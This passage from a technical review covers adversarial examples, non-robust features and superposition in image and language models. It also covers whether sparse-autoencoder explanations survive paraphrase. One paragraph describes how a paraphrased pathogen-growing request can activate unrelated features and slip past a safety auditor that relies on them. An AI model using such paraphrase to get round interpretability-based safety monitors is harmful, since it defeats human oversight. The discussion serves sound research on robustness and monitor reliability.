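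In another experiment, they tried to remove non-robust features from the training data. As in Engstrom and colleagues' experiment, they adjusted unrelated images to match the activations of the original training images in an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on the adjusted images produced a network with good accuracy under attack. When they made the images with an ordinary network instead, the newly trained network had almost no robustness. The adversarially trained network may have passed on its robustness through the images, as it may have through Noack and colleagues' target maps.

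Ilyas and colleagues conclude that if a network relies on non-robust features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. Removing those features should improve both its robustness and its explanations. A network that people could fully understand would not depend on patterns they cannot see, so this is one of the better theoretical arguments that interpretable networks are robust. But it would guarantee robustness only if all vulnerability came from such patterns.

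### Leaks and bugs

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, questioned the experiment with random target classes. Pushing a picture towards "deer" might add a faint trace of something people recognise, such as a green background. When the labels are otherwise random, even a faint trace helps predict them. Goh trained a linear classifier on these images using only ten robust features, and it labelled 23.5% of real test images correctly. Goh compares this with 88%, which seems to be the ImageNet figure. The CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. With the fixed rule, Goh's classifier scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so leakage does not explain that result.

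In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, also from 2019, Goh found a flaw in the definition, which counts a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a sensitive, useless one as useful and non-robust. One example is the score *u* + 10*v*, used earlier to explain why a gradient map might look like noise. An attacker would change only *v*, so a network trained on the relabelled images would learn to connect *u* with the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues' networks did better than that, which suggests that they had not learned from such mixtures alone.

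Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed attacks that exploit the quirks of a single network. They push one CIFAR-10 network towards the wrong label for an image while ten others still label it correctly. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with a fixed rule. The table shows the results for changes of up to 8/255.

| Attack | Fools the target network | Fools a newly trained network | Accuracy on real images after training on relabelled ones |
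|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

The network trained on Nakkiran's images labelled real photographs according to the fixed rule 75.9% of the time. It had learned to recognise cats and label them "deer". These adversarial examples contained almost no useful information about the target class.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. Casper also thinks most of them do, because Nakkiran had to add a special term to the attack to avoid those features. But Nakkiran gives another example in which ordinary training makes a network vulnerable. Each image is almost entirely black or almost entirely white, and 10% have the wrong label. A simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. An 18-layer network trained until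 it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer for almost every test image after a shift of 0.01. The same network was still robust after one pass through the data.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of a particular set of weights. Training on data that contains only human-recognisable patterns would not prevent them.

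### Three features in two neurons

The other account concerns how a network stores features. Suppose a layer has two neurons but has to represent fur, wheels and water. It can give each feature a direction, meaning a pattern of activity across the neurons:

- fur: (1, 0)
- wheels: (0.6, 0.8)
- water: (0.6, −0.8)

The next layer uses the first neuron's value as its measure of fur and discards values below 0.4. If an attacker adds wheels with a strength of 0.5 to an image that contains no fur, the neurons change by (0.3, 0.4). The fur measure rises to 0.3, which the next layer discards. If the attacker also adds water with a strength of 0.5, the effects on the second neuron cancel and the effects on the first add up, so the total change is (0.6, 0). The fur measure is now above 0.4, and the network detects fur.

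This arrangement is called superposition. It works well when most features are absent from most images, because few features then interfere at once. But an attacker can create combinations of features that hardly ever occur naturally. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) makes the same distinction for layers that compute with overlapping features, which can be reliable on average without being robust to an adversary.

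In a large layer, many small overlaps can matter more than a few big ones. Suppose the fur feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 other features, and nothing filters out low readings. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.05 can move the fur reading by 0.05 directly and by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 through the other features, for a total of 0.55, which is 11 times what it would be without overlap. If the limit is instead on the ℓ2 norm of the changes across all features, overlap multiplies the effect by only √(1 + 100 × 0.1²), or about 1.4.

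Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in a small network that compresses a list of features *x* into fewer neurons and then tries to reconstruct it:

$$x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b)$$

Without superposition, the row of *W*ᵀ*W* that reconstructs the first feature is (1, 0, 0, …). With superposition it is more like (1, ε, −ε, …), and each ε gives an attacker another way to alter that feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* tested this by making the features rarer, which led the network to store more of them, and attacking the network with ℓ2 changes of up to 10% of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension, measured as the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of neurons.

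They also briefly tried adversarial training, which reduced superposition. Eliminating it took attacks with 80% of the input's length. They hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

If superposition does cause vulnerability, it directly links robustness to one meaning of "interpretable". Overlapping features make neurons polysemantic, so a network with less superposition could be harder to fool and have neurons that are easier to name.

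### Casper's objections

Casper doubted that the toy experiment supported this conclusion, partly because it showed only a correlation. A network that has to learn more features also gives an attacker more features to exploit, and that might explain its vulnerability.

Casper also questioned the measure of features per dimension, because doubling a layer's weights in a ReLU network without biases quadruples the measure but need not change any predicted label. A commenter replied that the scale of the weights matters in Elhage and colleagues' network, which uses the same weights to compress the features and to reconstruct them. Doubling *W* would turn a feature of 1 into a reconstruction of about 4, greatly increasing the error. The commenter added that Elhage and colleagues' separate measure for individual features does not depend on scale and broadly agrees with the simpler one. Casper accepted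 the clarification, and the commenter agreed that the simpler measure would not work for other kinds of network.

Casper thought the most important objection was about network shape. Narrow layers should need more superposition, so deep, narrow networks should be easier to fool than shallow, wide ones of similar size and accuracy, but Huang and colleagues had found the opposite in 2022. The commenter saw no reason to expect more superposition in the narrow networks if both kinds had the same number of neurons and learned the same features. Casper answered that each neuron in a narrow layer still has to carry more information.

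Their disagreement was partly about whether to count superposition in each layer or across the whole network. Depth also changes many other things about a network, so comparing networks of different shapes is a weak test of either view.

### Changing superposition directly

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the toy experiment with 100 features, 20 neurons and a more conventional gradient attack. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip when the network stored pairs of features in opposite directions. The two features in a pair interfere little with each other, because activating one gives the other a negative value, which the ReLU sets to zero.

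Adversarially training the toy networks reduced superposition. The trained networks were often more robust than expected from their remaining superposition, so robustness seems to depend on the arrangement of the features as well as their number.

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that reconstructs a layer's activations from a long list of candidate features, using only a few at a time. For 18-layer ImageNet networks, the reconstruction was more accurate when the classifier was more robust. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other cause. But a robust network's activations might vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if the features overlapped just as much.

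Adversarial examples also activated more of the candidate features. In the last group of layers, unaltered images activated 126 on average, one-step FGSM examples 128, and PGD examples 351.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) came closer to answering Casper's first objection. Its toy classifiers had to decide which of several classes had the most evidence. When the middle layer had as many neurons as there were classes, the features did not overlap, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With fewer neurons than classes, attacks worked, and PGD found almost exactly the changes predicted from the overlaps. Stevinson and colleagues also forced one class's direction not to overlap with any other. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs. This separates the effect of overlap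 from that of the number of features better than changing how rare the features are does.

Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. When an attack changed the prediction from "truck" to "car", it also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as predicted from the overlaps between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in the other classes' scores was 0.89 when the layer had two neurons but only 0.16 when it had ten. These correlations concern which classes an attack disturbs, not how often it succeeds. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

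### When adversarial training adds features

If robustness required less superposition, adversarial training should always reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it does not. They used sparse autoencoders to estimate how a layer divides its activity among features. If feature *i* accounts for a share *p*ᵢ of the total, the effective number of features is

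$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

Four equally active features give *F* = 4. If one feature has 97% of the activity and three others have 1% each, *F* is about 1.2. Their measure of superposition is *F* divided by the number of neurons.

They adversarially trained networks of different sizes on tasks of varying difficulty. With two classes, the number of effective features as much as doubled. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half their effective features, while some later layers quadrupled theirs.

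This result contradicts the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition. Bereska and colleagues say in their abstract that it also contradicts the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability, but they changed the networks' robustness, not their superposition, and they acknowledge that the causal relationship remains open. A network could store more features and still become harder to fool if the features' arrangement reduced interference, which *F* does not measure.

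Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect this account to the one about non-robust features. In a toy network with 20 neurons, Elimadi made 30 features large and 70 small, and called the large ones robust and the small ones non-robust. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 small features at every level of rarity tested, while ordinary training sometimes kept all 100. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training discards non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so reduces superposition.

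The result depends heavily on how Elimadi built the data. The large features were 30 times the size of the small ones, so the same proportional error adds 900 times less to the squared-error loss in a small feature than in a large one. The attack could also make changes more than four times as large as a small feature's largest value. The network would probably drop features that add so little to the loss and are so easily swamped, whatever they meant. If Elimadi's explanation is right, the fall in superposition may be only a by-product of robustness, and reducing superposition in some other way might not make a network more robust.

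Researchers have tested both causal directions only in toy networks.

| Study | What the researchers changed | Does superposition affect vulnerability? | Does adversarial training affect superposition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues, toy networks | Rarity of features; adversarial training | Yes, more superposition meant more vulnerability | Yes, it fell |
| Gorton and Lewis, toy networks | Rarity of features; adversarial training | Yes, with one dip | Yes, it fell |
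| Gorton and Lewis, ImageNet networks | Strength of adversarial training | No test | It seemed to fall, by an indirect measure |
| Stevinson and colleagues, toy classifiers | Numbers of classes and neurons; overlap of one class | Yes | No test |
| Stevinson and colleagues, vision transformers | Width of a late layer; weight decay | Overlap predicted the pattern of attacks | No test |
| Bereska and colleagues, image classifiers | Adversarial training; task difficulty; network size | No test | It rose or fell |
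| Elimadi, toy networks | Adversarial training; size of features | No test | Yes, it fell |

### Evidence from language models

There is very little evidence about this link in language models. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) reports what appears to be the first controlled comparison of how easily researchers can reverse-engineer ordinary and adversarially trained language models. According to Elimadi, the closest earlier work either located the parts of GPT-2 Small that adversarial examples affect or combined attacks with an analysis of internal circuits in several languages.

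Elimadi continued training GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model, on a billion tokens of text. One copy received ordinary training, and six received adversarial training of different strengths. The attacks changed the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, not the words themselves. In the main comparison, an attack raised the ordinary model's loss by 1.64 and the most robust model's by 0.36.

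Both models still completed sentences such as "Anna and Tom met, and Tom gave the keys to" with the right name more than 99% of the time. By two measures, the robust model's internal representations were simpler. A sparse autoencoder reconstructed its activations with 2.7% less error, and the model used 26% fewer of the autoencoder's features on this task.

Elimadi then tested how many of the model's 32,491 internal connections were needed to reproduce its behaviour. The test swaps the names in the sentence, restores the original signals on selected connections, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right name returns.

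| Preference recovered | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections, ordinary model | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Connections, robust model | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Simpler representations came with a smaller circuit only when the explanation had to account for at least 90% of the behaviour. Circuits were also smaller at 90% and 95% in the other adversarially trained models and with a second collection of text. The counts are approximate because Elimadi tried only certain circuit sizes.

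This is evidence that robustness can make a language model easier to analyse, at least for one task in a small model. It does not test whether a more interpretable language model would be harder to fool. On a second task, comparing years, the robust model performed worse, so its smaller circuit there may simply reflect weaker ability.

### Explanations that change with a synonym

Researchers often explain language models with sparse autoencoders or with transcoders, which imitate one of a model's layers using features that people can label. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) call both tools interpretable replacement networks and test whether small changes in wording alter the explanations they give. In their illustration, a request activates features related to growing a pathogen, but a paraphrase of it activates features related to workplace culture.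 A safety auditor who relied on these features would let the paraphrased request through.

They tested replacement networks for five families of language model. For each sentence, they compared the 20 most active features before and after a change. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in either. The table shows averages across layers for three of the autoencoders.

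| Model | One word replaced by a synonym | All content words before the target replaced | Sentence rephrased by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

A score of 0.37 means about 11 of the 20 features stayed the same, and 0.13 means fewer than five did. The GPT-2 transcoder was steadier than the autoencoder, with a score of 0.79 after a single synonym substitution.

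An unstable explanation may still be correct, because the model's own computation may have changed. Ladner and Althoff therefore used formal verification, rather than attacks, to prove a limit on how far a replacement could differ from the layer it imitates. The proof covers a region of possible activations around a sentence, but it treats each layer separately and does not yet extend to a complete model. For GPT-2, the mismatch grew in later layers.

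Retraining a GPT-2 autoencoder with this guarantee in mind reduced the proven maximum mismatch by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features could be proven to stay active under all the allowed changes. The paper attributes this partly to the language model, whose next-word prediction changed after 21% of the single-synonym replacements.

When researchers use an autoencoder only to inspect a language model's activations, the model gives exactly the same answers with or without it. Improving the autoencoder can therefore make the model easier to interpret without making it more robust to adversarial inputs.
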